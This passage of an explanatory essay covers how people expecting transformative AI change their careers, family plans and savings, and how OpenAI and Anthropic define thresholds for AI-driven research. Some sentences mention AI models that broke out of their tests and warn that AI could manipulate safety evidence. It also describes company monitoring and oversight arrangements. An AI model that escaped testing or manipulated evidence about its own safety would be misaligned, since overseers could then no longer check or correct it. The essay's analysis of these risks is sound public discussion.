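The calculation is different for a student who is halfway through. Suppose she has 100 left to pay, and gets the whole premium if she finishes and none of it if she doesn't. Finishing is then worth the money unless the yearly chance is above about 17%. Clymer gave no exact figure, but if his "very high chance" meant 90% within twenty years, spread evenly, it would be about 11% a year. On that forecast, finishing his degree would have been worth the money, though starting one would not. His fear for programmers'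 jobs was therefore a weaker reason to leave than his wish to work on AI safety while it could still make a difference.

The example leaves out several things that could change the answer. Employers pay part of the premium because they treat a degree as a sign of ability and persistence. Someone who has won a place at Columbia or MIT has already shown some of both, so she may lose less than 30 a year by leaving. She would also lose contacts, though Blair, who joined the Center for AI Safety partly to meet people who shared her concern, may have found better ones there. A foreign student can lose far more by leaving, because an American student visa depends on enrolment and the main visa for skilled workers normally requires a degree or its equivalent.

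The option to return may matter most. If the university will take a student back after a year, and she retires at the same age as she otherwise would, a gap year costs her about one year of the premium, or 30, minus anything she earns. During that year she finds out whether she can get a job in AI safety and sees more AI progress before committing herself. Clymer therefore risked much less by taking a gap year than he would have by dropping out, as long as he could still go back. A student who stays enrolled can also change her plans. If she sees the premium vanish in her second year, she can leave without paying for the rest of her degree.

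### Changing subject because of AI

Far more students have changed their subject. *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* reports an October 2025 survey of 3,801 American students by Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, which promotes higher education. In the survey, 16% of students, including 21% of men and 12% of women, said they had already changed their major or field because of AI's potential impact.

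Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026) reports that 47% of students had given at least a fair amount of thought to changing majors because of what AI might do to jobs or industries. The share was 70% among technology students and 71% in vocational fields, compared with 52% in engineering. Technology and vocational fields also attracted students, which suggests that students disagree about which jobs are safe. Poets & Quants' *AI Pushing Students to Consider Changing Majors* (2026) reports that those who had already switched because of AI were most likely to be in vocational (26%) or technology (25%) programmes.

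A survey by the company Superhuman found a higher figure. Politis' *AI Anxiety Is Pushing College Students to Change Their Majors* reports that 22% of Superhuman's respondents had changed their major or concentration over worries about the job market. But people can worry about the job market without thinking of AI, and the two surveys used differently worded questions, so the results don't show that switching became more common.

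Both figures may also overstate the effect of AI. Gallup recruited its respondents from an opt-in panel, and students with strong views about AI may have been more likely to answer. About a third of American bachelor's students change their major within three years, and a student who was bored with programming may now cite AI as the reason for a change she would have made anyway.

The answers also don't show how many students expect a Singularity. A student who switches from programming to nursing because companies are hiring fewer junior programmers expects that in ten years nurses will still be working for wages and qualifications will still be useful. That is the ordinary scenario with a different mix of jobs. A student who expected extinction or abundance within ten years would have little financial reason to prefer one subject to another. Changing subject therefore looks more like a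 sign of worry about jobs than of belief in a Singularity, although a student who expects the lost-wages scenario to arrive slowly might also look for the occupation that AI will take last.

AI has also persuaded some people to study. In the Gallup survey, 12% of students said that concern about AI's effect on the job market was an important reason for enrolling. Among employers, 74% told Gallup (2026) that degrees or credentials would matter at least as much at their organisation in five years as they do now. That is encouraging for the first years of a career, but in the example most of the premium comes much later. The student survey covered only people who were enrolled, so it missed students who, like Clymer or Blair, had already left. A better survey would follow everyone who started in a given year and ask them how likely they thought each scenario was before asking what they had changed.

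### The last years of work

People who already have a career face the opposite question of whether to keep working. In *My last three years of work*, Balwit (2024) wrote at 25 that the next three years might be the last in which she worked. She was chief of staff to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *Palladium* magazine published the essay, which later became known as *My Last Five Years of Work*, though the opening still gave three years.

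Balwit expected AI to outdo people first at anything a remote worker can do, such as copywriting, tax preparation and customer service, and this included most of her own job. She expected plumbers, gardeners and hairdressers to keep their jobs longer because robots were improving more slowly, and regulation to protect some jobs in medicine and government for a time. She also thought that people would still prefer human babysitters, counsellors and priests, even where a machine could do the work as well.

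BestHub's undated profile, *Anthropic's Only Direct Report*, still lists her as chief of staff, so she seems to have kept the job. Her three years run until May 2027, so her forecast has not yet failed, and she had said only that these "might" be her last years of work. Expecting her wages to end soon would give her a good reason to stay and earn them, especially at a company whose shares may become very valuable if she is right. But a colleague who expected to work until 67 would probably have stayed too, so her career shows no visible effect of the belief.

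### Giving up shares

Resigning from such a company is better evidence of what a person believes, particularly if they give up money to do so. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now directs the AI Futures Project, joined OpenAI in 2022 and left in April 2024. At the time, OpenAI's exit agreement banned former employees from ever criticising the company. Willison quotes Kelsey Piper, a journalist who had seen the agreement, as writing that anyone who refused to sign it could lose all their vested equity, meaning shares or similar rights they had already earned.

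Kokotajlo refused because he wanted to stay free to criticise OpenAI, though he was still under a duty of confidentiality that he had accepted when he joined. In an online discussion started by the user simeon_c, he estimated that the equity he gave up would have made up about 85% of his family's net worth, although he found it hard to value. He wasn't sure whether the sacrifice had been worth it.

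After Piper's report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. Kokotajlo may therefore not have lost the money, but he expected to lose it when he made the decision.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that employees had to stay six months before any shares vested, so he left two months before he would have earned any, although Axios wrote in the headline that he "gave up his equity". He did not name a sum, and he kept the shares he had earned at OpenAI. Leaving when he did still probably cost him a lot of money. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing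 to sell shares to the public as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

The amount of money a person gives up for a belief is an unreliable measure of how strongly they hold it, because believers may not value money as other people do. If Kokotajlo thought there was an even chance that extinction or abundance would soon make wealth useless, his shares were worth only about half as much to him as to a colleague who expected an ordinary future. If he expected the lost-wages scenario, they were worth more, because a stake in an AI company is about the best insurance against it. The same sacrifice could therefore come from a strong belief in extinction or a strong sense of duty, and we can't tell which from the amount.

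Giving up the money also left Kokotajlo free to criticise OpenAI and let Coxon say that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". A critic who still held the shares would have been easier to dismiss as someone promoting his company's technology. Coxon might have done more good by waiting two months and giving the proceeds to AI safety, but then he couldn't have said that he had nothing to gain.

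Resigning at a personal sacrifice shows that someone is sincere, but it doesn't show that they are right. Coxon wrote that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and his post had over 115 million views within days. Fortune (2026) reported, with evident sympathy, that the journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" because he gave no specific instances of negligence. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its rivals, and that he was worried about what the pressure to race would do later. His warning is therefore a forecast about incentives, which readers can assess without inside information.

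### Hunger strikes

In September 2025, three men went on hunger strike outside the offices of AI companies. Guido Reichstadter began on 1 September outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, taking only water, vitamins and electrolytes. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, and Denys Sheremet began their own strikes outside Google DeepMind in London a few days later. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) reports their demands. Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop developing dangerous AI and use its resources to end the race through international negotiations. He also wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to explain what right he had to risk other people's lives. Trazzi asked DeepMind to halt if the other companies did the same.

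Trazzi stopped fasting within about a week, after he fainted and two doctors advised him to eat. Reichstadter was still fasting after two weeks, and Anthropic had not publicly responded by then.

Miller had expected believers to take better care of themselves so they would live to see paradise. The strikers risked their health because they feared extinction and thought they might help prevent it. Reichstadter mentioned the danger to his children's lives as well as his own. A parent who reasons this way may accept a danger she would avoid if only her own future were at stake.

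Temperament may explain protesters' choices as much as the forecast does. In April 2022 Reichstadter fasted for 14 days to press the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate emergency. Reichstadter, who had owned a jewellery business in Florida, later told Zhou (2025), in *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco*, that he had put a 20-year career on hold and moved to San Francisco that same year to warn people about AI. The move suggests that AI did change his life, but he had already been willing to starve himself for a cause. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist considering her own strike, had become concerned about AI only three months earlier, after meeting Reichstadter at a protest about immigration. She mentioned lost jobs, privacy and the energy that data centres use, which are concerns that don't depend on a Singularity.

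### Working for the companies they fear

Two of Coxon's former colleagues also thought the danger was real. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, that is, for making it pursue the goals its makers intend. Samuel Marks, who heads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. All three feared extinction, but only Coxon resigned, so no one could have predicted from that fear alone who would leave.

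One argument for joining or staying at an AI company is that somebody will build advanced AI anyway, so it seems better for careful people to build it. Marks said that companies continue partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors and partly because of commercial pressure. Safety researchers may also need access to the most capable models, which few people outside the companies have. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has argued that people will need more powerful AI to make later AI safe, though Nolan reports that Pachocki also favours a slowdown and binding rules for every company.

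The case for leaving is that every competitor can use the same reasoning. Coxon described Anthropic's staff as "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. If OpenAI's staff believe the same about Anthropic, each company hurries to stay ahead of the other, and both have less time to be careful. Coxon told Axios that people at Anthropic sometimes showed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pressing on.

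Each side can also misuse the fact that companies replace people who leave. Suppose a careful researcher would find 12 dangerous faults a year and the next candidate would find 10. She prevents two faults a year by joining, not 12, and would let through only two more a year by resigning. An employee who defends her job by saying that the company would build the AI without her can't also take credit for everything she does there. Her argument is strongest if she is much better than whoever would replace her, or much more willing to object.

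The effect of quitting also depends on the kind of work a person does. Coxon researched how to train models, so his departure may have slowed the company slightly. If Hubinger left, Anthropic would lose someone who works on alignment, and its models might reach the market just as soon. One can consistently think that Coxon was right to leave and that Hubinger is right to stay. The distinction is less clear when safety work makes a product reliable enough to sell, since the company can then earn more and build faster.

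OpenAI's record gives safety staff some reason to doubt their influence. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that of roughly 30 people who had worked there on AGI safety, about 16 remained by August 2024, and he described the departures as people "individually giving up". In February 2026 Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic to become OpenAI's head of preparedness, responsible for severe risks. He wrote of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" when he announced the move, according to StartupTalky's *OpenAI Brings in Ex-Anthropic Talent Ahead of Launch of Powerful AI Systems*. Later that year OpenAI broke up its preparedness team. This was the third safety group the company had dismantled, after its superalignment and AGI readiness teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*.

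There is some evidence on the other side. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training. Nolan attributes this partly to growing concern among staff, and more than 1,300 employees at several companies had signed an open letter in July. The companies were also investigating models that had broken out of their tests, so it is unclear how much the employees contributed. A person can also try to influence a company without building its products. Paul Christiano, the founder of a nonprofit that researches alignment, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in 2026 and sits on the committee that oversees safety across OpenAI.

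Taking such a job is weaker evidence of belief than resigning from one. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI advertised the preparedness post at about $550,000. A person might accept it because she fears a catastrophe or because she wants the salary, and her contract alone would not show which. For someone who expects to lose her wages to AI, a few years at that salary would also be a sensible way to prepare.

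The number of people in AI safety work has risen quickly. By rough estimates, organisations in the field had the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, which is growth of around 40% a year. The estimates are partly guesses based on organisations' websites, and they miss many academics. They also leave out people who joined and then left, so more people entered the field than the growth shows. Some of the growth surely reflects new funding and better pay.

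Many newcomers pass through groups like MIT AI Alignment, whose former members have gone on to METR and Redwood Research, but also to OpenAI and Anthropic. In the 2025 estimates, about 85 of the roughly 600 technical safety researchers worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Those companies employed many more people to make their models more capable, and nobody has counted how many of those employees took the job because they expected a Singularity.

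## Children, shelters and the use of time

Having a child is permanent in a way that resigning from an AI company usually isn't. Some people who expect a Singularity have decided against children because of AI, while others with equally alarming forecasts have become parents. They also disagree about whether to prepare a shelter and whether to do now what they had planned for old age.

### Whether to have children

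David Krueger, who puts the chance of extinction above 50%, has no children. Vesti.bg's *Майките срещу AI*, the Bulgarian version of a CNN report, says this is partly because he worries about what will happen if people lose control of AI. He might have remained childless even without that worry.

Daniel Kokotajlo changed his plans after his forecast changed, as Jeff Kaufman did with his donations. Kokotajlo had one child when he wrote that he didn't have a second because his estimate of the chance of advanced AI by 2040 had risen from 30% to over 70%, and that he had since come to expect it even sooner. He thought the decision depended largely on whether a person was working to reduce the danger and whether a child would get in the way of that work, as it would for him.

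In the same discussion, a man who had worked at MIRI for about four years wrote that he was having a child that year, although he considered himself one of the most pessimistic forecasters. He strongly objected to the idea that a childhood can be happy only if there is hope for the future, and thought that young children enjoy their lives without it.

Julia Wise, who is married to Jeff Kaufman, made a similar argument in *Raising children on the eve of AI*. She thinks a reasonably happy life that ends early is better than never being born. In the 1980s, a friend's parents asked their priest whether they could have a child despite the risk of nuclear war, and he said yes. Wise's older children told her they were glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer. Children may say what they think their parents hope to hear, though, and Wise acknowledges there is little good data on children's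 happiness.

Other parents point out that for most of history a large share of children died in childhood, and people had them anyway. The comparison is imperfect because those parents had little control over pregnancy and could hope that some of their children would survive. A more serious objection is that AI might lead to something worse than death, such as a future full of suffering. Wise's argument works only if the child's life is good while it lasts, so it doesn't address that fear.

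A comment in the online discussion *Would you have a baby in 2024?* considers the parents' own interests. The first few years of a child's life take time, sleep and money, so if the world ends soon, parents might get the hard years without the rewards. Suppose the first three years are as unpleasant for a couple as each later year is pleasant, and the yearly risk of extinction is constant. Having the child is then worthwhile for them unless they think the chance of extinction within those three years is about half or more. Even if Krueger's figure meant an even chance within five years, it would imply only about a one-in-three chance within three. Short timelines alone are therefore a weak reason for people who want children not to have them, unless they are thinking of the child's interests or, like Kokotajlo, of their work.

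One father in that discussion already had four children and wouldn't have decided against them because of AI. But he agreed that they leave less time for making AI go well, so having children might be less of a good idea for an alignment researcher.

Some people would rather wait. In *My kids won't be workers*, the writer wants to see the effects of AGI before having children and expects to decide in their thirties. The risk of waiting depends on when AGI arrives. A woman who is 28 in 2026 would be 32 if it arrived in 2030. But the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives only a 25% chance that it will arrive by 2039, when she would be 41, even assuming that it comes this century. The demographer Henri Leridon estimated in 2004 that a woman who starts trying at 30 has a 91% chance of conceiving without treatment within four years and carrying the child to birth, compared with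 64% for a woman who starts at 40. If she waits for AGI and the slower forecast is right, she may no longer be able to have children.

### What surveys show about family plans

No published survey seems to have asked people both when they expect transformative AI and whether that has changed their plans for children. The nearest comparison is with climate change. Asia Business Daily's *I Don't Want to Have Children on a Climate-Changing Earth* reports a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, in which four in ten said climate change made them afraid to have children. People who are afraid to have children may still decide to have them, and many respondents were too young to be making the decision.

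Broader surveys suggest more ordinary obstacles to having children. The United Nations Population Fund polled more than 108,000 adults under 40 in 73 countries and territories, according to DevelopmentAid's *Young people value partnership and parenthood but barriers block their dreams* (2026). It concluded that economic and housing constraints, not a rejection of family life, were driving down birth rates.

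AI could still be part of those economic constraints. *Artificial intelligence and fertility* (Adserà, 2025), a demographer's essay, lists jobs and income among the ways AI may affect births. Swissinfo's *Swiss birth rate hits all-time low as new challenge looms* reports that couples fear AI will make them superfluous. A couple who put off a child because one of them might lose a translation job would probably tell a pollster that they couldn't afford it. Like students who change subject, they could worry about AI without expecting a Singularity. Birth rates had also been falling for decades before ChatGPT, so a further fall would not show that people had started to expect a Singularity.

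### Shelters and emergency supplies

In August 2025, Rob Price reported in Business Insider on an AI researcher he called Henry, who saw roughly a 50% chance that AI would become advanced enough to threaten humanity within a few years. According to Holistic News' *Are They Warning Us, or Selling Fear?*, which summarised the article, Henry wanted to build a shelter with high-quality air filters and three years of food. He hoped it would protect him from pathogens that AI created or helped people create. Price agreed not to name him, so readers can't check how much progress he made on the shelter.

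Ulrik Horn founded the company Fønix to sell shelters of this kind for $39,000. He told Price that AI could make "mirror life" possible within five to ten years. Mirror bacteria would be made of mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms, and immune systems might not recognise them. Scientists who warned about mirror bacteria in *Science* in 2024 thought the bacteria were probably at least a decade away. Horn may be right about the danger, but he earns money when other people believe in it.

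A shelter like this usually has a fan that pushes in filtered air and keeps the pressure inside slightly higher than outside, so air leaks out through any gaps instead of in. It works well against some threats but not at all against others.

| Threat | What a filtered shelter with stored food could do |
|---|---|
| An engineered virus that spreads through the air | Keep people from catching it, if they enter before they are infected |
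| Mirror bacteria | Keep them out at first, but they might still be outside when the food runs out |
| Nuclear fallout | Filter out radioactive dust, though the walls also have to block radiation |
| Failure of food or water supplies | Feed the household until the stores run out |
| An AI that tries to kill everyone | Probably nothing, because it could find the shelter or wait |
| Loss of wages | Nothing, and the household has spent money it may need |

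Many people already have some protection from fallout. Fortune (2024) reports that the US government's emergency agency advises people to get inside after a nuclear explosion and stay there for at least a day, ideally in a basement and away from outside walls.

Kokotajlo argues that a shelter would help in only a few futures, because most outcomes with advanced AI leave either everyone dead or everyone fine. James Norris, another of the people Price interviewed, has built a "survival sanctuary" at a secret location in Southeast Asia and offers to help others build their own. He also warns that AI will lead to human extinction if people continue to ignore the danger, though his sanctuary would probably not protect its occupants from an AI that tried to kill everyone.

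Even a small chance that a shelter will help can justify buying one, though. Someone who values her life at $10 million should be willing to pay $39,000 for a shelter that raises her chance of survival by about 0.4 percentage points. If she sees a 5% chance of a pandemic that would kill her outside a shelter, and a one-in-five chance that she would get inside in time and outlast it, the shelter adds one percentage point and is worth the price. If she puts the chance of such a pandemic at 1%, the shelter adds only 0.2 points, which is too little to justify the price. The calculation assumes that she would value her life as much after the disaster as before. Most people could get some of the same protection much more cheaply with good masks and a few weeks of food, which would also be useful in an ordinary flood or power cut.

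### What Altman and Sutskever said

Sam Altman is one of two OpenAI leaders whom reporters often cite as evidence that people who build AI are preparing for the end of the world. He told The New Yorker in 2016 that he had guns, gold, potassium iodide, antibiotics, batteries, water and gas masks, as well as land in Big Sur, on the California coast, that he could fly to. He seems to have meant this literally. The disasters he mentioned included an attack by AI, a synthetic virus and a nuclear war, and most of his supplies suit the last two better than the first. Potassium iodide, for example, protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine. In 2023 Altman said that none of his preparations would help if AGI went wrong.

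Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told colleagues in 2023 that the company would definitely build a bunker before it released AGI, according to Karen Hao's 2025 book on OpenAI. He expected governments to want the technology so badly that its main scientists would need protection from other people, rather than from the AI. He added that going into the bunker would be optional. That sounds like a joke, but other people told Hao that he often mentioned a bunker. Hetzner and Ivanova (2025) quote a researcher who was present and who took Sutskever to be among those who thought AGI would bring about "literally a rapture", though this is only one colleague's opinion. There is no report that OpenAI built a bunker.

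### Doing things sooner

The 34-year-old blog commenter who was giving retirement saving a lower priority had also decided not to put off anything on their bucket list. Another reader planned to eat out more and rent a slightly nicer apartment, and to work longer if the world still seemed normal in 2050. The Korineks' expensive holiday was a similar choice.

Bringing a planned expense forward costs less than adding a new one. Suppose a woman plans to spend $6,000 on a trip in twenty years, and her savings grow by 3% a year after inflation. If she waits, the $6,000 grows to about $10,800, enough to take the trip and have $4,800 left. Going now means giving up that $4,800, while taking an extra trip now means giving up the whole $10,800. A believer who fears extinction can therefore get much of the benefit by reordering her plans, without spending much more in total. The fear of extinction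 is also the best reason to hurry, because in the abundance scenario she would have more money and time to travel later, and in the lost-wages scenario she might need the $4,800.

Some believers respond by working harder. Haroon Choudery, a former data analyst at Facebook, told Price that he had only a few years left to build wealth for himself and his children before AGI made work like his irrelevant. Jason Liu, an AI consultant who also talked to Price, thinks AGI will let people immerse themselves in entertainment. He has taken up jiu-jitsu and ceramics, but he turned to physical activities after chronic hand strain ended his career as a software engineer, and he might have done so without any views on AI.

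### The advice to live normally

*AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (Mowshowitz, 2023) advises readers to live a normal life and avoid drastic, irreversible changes based on a specific forecast. Mowshowitz argues that this is better for their mental health, keeps them in touch with friends and colleagues, and prepares them in case the future turns out to be ordinary. He thinks that saving, a career and children keep their value in many possible futures. But he makes some allowance for his forecast by recommending that readers give fun a somewhat higher priority and do the most important things on their bucket lists early.

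People worried about AI often cite a passage that C. S. Lewis wrote in 1948 about the atomic bomb. Lewis reminded his readers that they were all going to die anyway, and that the bomb had only added one more way to die early. If it came, he wanted them to be working, reading, bathing the children or talking to friends, "not huddled together like frightened sheep and thinking about bombs."

Lewis's advice is good for people who can't do anything about the danger, since worrying would only spoil the time they have. It is less helpful for someone who could reduce the danger by changing jobs. Extinction would also be worse than everyone dying separately, as Lewis's readers already expected to, because nobody would be left to continue what they had cared about. But neither point is a reason to think about AI all evening, and safety researchers still have to look after their children.

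The Algorithmic Bridge's *How to Draft a Low-Cost AGI-Proof Plan* suggests, as a compromise, writing down a plan for a world with AGI but not acting on it yet. The blogger warns that anyone who cashes in all their savings because of a mistaken prediction could ruin their future. Practising equanimity comes first on his list of eight things to do. Writing a plan takes little time or money, but the plan is useful only if its owner can recognise when to start. Someone who decides in advance which sign to act on, such as AI taking over most of her job, is less likely to act on a frightening week of news or to keep waiting after the sign has appeared.

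### Anxiety and burnout

Many believers describe distress. In the post where he questioned saving for retirement, Steven Adler also wrote that he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development and had the same doubts about where to raise a family, according to VICE's *Another OpenAI Researcher Quit—and Said He's 'Pretty Terrified'*. In September 2026 the fear spread well beyond people who work on AI. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026), CNN's original English report, opens with Molly Kinder coming across warnings about AI as she walked home from her children's school. Kinder had left the Brookings Institution, where she was a researcher, to found an organisation focused on AI and jobs, but she said she reacted as a mother. According to Vesti.bg, she cleared her schedule that morning to write about her fears.

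Liz Black, a writer near Philadelphia with a three-year-old son, described the danger as a constant quiet noise at the back of her mind. She tries to concentrate on him instead. A therapist from North Carolina went to Washington with Pause AI US, a group that wants to halt development of the most advanced AI. She showed congressional staff a photograph of her 16-year-old daughter and ended every meeting in tears. Other parents wrote online that they felt guilty about having had a child.

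Like other press reports about believers, these accounts don't show how common such distress is. No published study seems to measure burnout among AI safety researchers or compare their anxiety with that of people in similar jobs. Such a study would have to separate the effects of the forecast from those of long hours, insecure funding and disputes with employers. It would also have to include people who had left the field, since a survey of current staff would miss anyone who burned out and quit. Anxious people may be more likely to accept alarming forecasts, so a link between anxiety and belief wouldn't show which came first.

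Fear also doesn't necessarily increase as the danger gets closer. Krueger told CNN that he felt more hopeful than he could remember feeling in more than 15 years of worrying about AI, because the public had finally begun to discuss it. *Maybe AI risk shouldn't affect your life plan all that much* warns that an "apocalyptic mood" can harm mental health and long-term planning. A person in that mood may give up on things she could still do or enjoy, whether or not the forecast is right.

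### Close communities

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks the way believers live helps keep their views extreme. He told Price that in Silicon Valley many intelligent, like-minded people live and work together, read similar forums and listen to similar podcasts. Once they are deep inside an extreme view of AI, he said, "it's hard to get out." This could affect all the decisions in this section. Someone whose friends are mostly postponing children or buying air filters may find it odd not to do the same, and may rarely meet anyone who asks what she will do if the forecast is wrong.

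Thorstad's point does reduce how much the believers' agreement should count. Suppose the odds given to a forecast should double for each informed person who reaches it independently. Ten such people would multiply the odds by 1,024. If nine of them adopted the view from the tenth, the odds should only double.

But explaining a belief socially, or comparing it to religion, doesn't settle whether it is true. Some of the same circles were alarmed about Covid-19 in February 2020, before most Americans were, and reading the same forums helped them prepare. People who dismiss the danger from AI also have friends and colleagues who agree with them, so the argument would count against their confidence too. Thorstad recommends caution about sensational predictions, but he has slightly increased his own savings because of AI.

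## How AI companies plan for an intelligence explosion

Most people who expect an intelligence explosion can change only their own plans, but the companies that build AI can also affect when it happens and how carefully people prepare. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI to take over AI research, and they have written that expectation into a charter, investment terms and safety policies. Anyone can compare these documents with what the companies did later, which is harder with a remark like Ilya Sutskever's about a bunker. But both companies wrote their own documents and have since changed important parts of them.

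### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit when it published its charter in 2018. Its goal was AGI, which it defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It worried that the last stage before AGI would become a race that left no time for safety precautions. It therefore promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

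Ordinary companies don't offer to help a rival that is about to beat them. The promise makes sense for people who think the first AGI could decide everyone's future, because then how carefully it is built matters more than who builds it. The Singularity Institute had already changed its aim because it feared that AI would be built in a hurry.

Under the charter, OpenAI itself judges whether a rival is careful, shares its values and is close to success. The trigger is also hard to apply when several companies are close together. Suppose an OpenAI executive thinks there is an 80% chance that somebody will build AGI within two years, and that four companies are equally likely to be first. If "success" means building AGI first, each rival has only a 20% chance, so none meets the condition even though AGI is probably near. If it means building AGI at all, all four might meet the condition at once,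 and the charter has no rule for which should help which.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI cited the promise as one way it had tried to give itself good incentives. Another was a cap on investors' returns, meant to remove the temptation to risk a catastrophe for unlimited profit. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would drop the cap, which it said had made sense when there might be "one dominant AGI effort" but not when there were many AGI companies. One could argue the opposite, because a limit on profits weakens the motive to race, and that motive does more harm when several companies are racing.

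Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, did not repeat the charter's promise to stop competing. He expected that OpenAI would at times need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is weaker than the promise, because a company can collaborate in this way and still try to finish first. It is also broader, because it could apply to a joint slowdown in which no rival is ahead. Altman didn't mention the charter, so it is unclear whether he meant the new principles to replace it.

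### A warning about money

OpenAI also warned investors that it might be hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world" and advised them to think of an investment as something like a donation. NDTV's headline, *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?*, went further than OpenAI, which had said only that the role of money was uncertain. The same OpenAI notice warned that investors could lose everything, which is a usual warning from companies with large losses, so the notice may reflect legal caution as well as belief.

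Investors still wanted shares in OpenAI. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported that SoftBank was leading a funding round that valued the company at $300 billion, while current and former employees were selling $6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion. The buyers presumably expected money to stay useful long enough for them to enjoy a profit. The sellers may have expected the same, or they may have wanted to spread their risks.

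OpenAI has since adopted a more conventional structure. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all its investors have held ordinary shares since October 2025. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the company and owns 26% of it, a stake worth about $130 billion at that time. The Foundation will receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. These figures imply a company value of over $5 trillion in 2040, if it issues no new shares. The arrangement benefits the Foundation only if shares and charitable donations still matter then.

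OpenAI's leaders could have made this choice while still expecting AGI. If money becomes useless, the extra shares will be worthless, but they will have cost the Foundation almost nothing. Like the saver choosing between bonds and shares, the leaders could ignore the futures in which their choice made no difference.

### Measuring when AI takes over research

An intelligence explosion would probably begin when AI did most AI research, so OpenAI and Anthropic both try to define that point in their safety frameworks. A safety framework is a written policy that ties a company's precautions to what its models can do. The table compares the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* with the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI has been revising its rules, and Axios reported in August 2026 that it would rewrite them.

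| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | "High": the model helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | None |
| Higher threshold | "Critical": the model is a superhuman research scientist, or new generations of models arrive in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, for several months | Models could replace all research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed and seems likely to accelerate further |
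| What the higher threshold requires | Stop further development until OpenAI has defined adequate safeguards | Carry out planned security, monitoring and testing work and publish the results; delay development only in certain competitive situations |
| Who decides | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group; the board can reverse them | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer; the board must approve in some cases |

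OpenAI's requirement is stricter, but its threshold may be reached too late. For the second "Critical" test, OpenAI gave the example of a generation of progress in four weeks. A company that waited three months to make sure that pace would last would have built about three more generations. The other test, a superhuman AI research scientist, could give an earlier warning if OpenAI can recognise such a system.

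Anthropic explains its doubling test with an example. In an ordinary year, a company might use three times as much computing power and make its methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. AI can probably improve methods faster than anyone can build data centres. If computing power still only tripled, methods would have to become 27 times as efficient in a year, the equivalent of three ordinary years' improvement. A company's AI could therefore double the pace of research on methods without meeting the test.

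In July Anthropic added that steady or slowing progress would not meet the doubling test, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. This rule is reasonable for a test of whether an explosion has started, because an explosion means progress accelerates. But a company could depend on AI for most of its research, including safety research, while progress stayed steady. The test of whether AI could replace all the research staff might still detect that dependence. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

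In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. This comes close to meeting the doubling test, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. METR compared the new pace with Anthropic's historical rate, but the policy also requires a comparison with the fastest progress sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Anthropic would also have to judge whether the trend was likely to accelerate.

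Once a model reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to keep searchable records of all important AI development and use AI to look for dangerous behavior by both employees and models. It also plans ambitious security projects, systematic tests of its models' goals and an outside review of its risk report. It recommends a much more demanding standard for the industry as a whole, but does not promise to meet it unilaterally. Under that standard, a developer should make a strong argument that even well-resourced states couldn't steal its models for catastrophic use, that its own chief executive couldn't misuse them, and that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe themselves. Anthropic warns that by then AI might have done much of the research behind such an argument and could have manipulated the evidence.

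The people who decide whether a model has reached a threshold work for the company that would lose money from a delay. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's scaling policy, make the final decision. If their case for continuing depends heavily on how dangerous rivals' models are, they need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. At least 200 employees see the complete risk report, and any of them could object.

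A committee of the OpenAI Foundation oversees safety across the company. In *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours interview about the 2025 restructuring, the lawyer Tyler Whitmer pointed out that the committee had four part-time volunteer members and no permanent staff. Paul Christiano has since joined it, but even an expert member would need staff and timely access to information to challenge the company's engineers, especially if new generations of models arrived every few weeks.

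### Why Anthropic weakened its promise to pause

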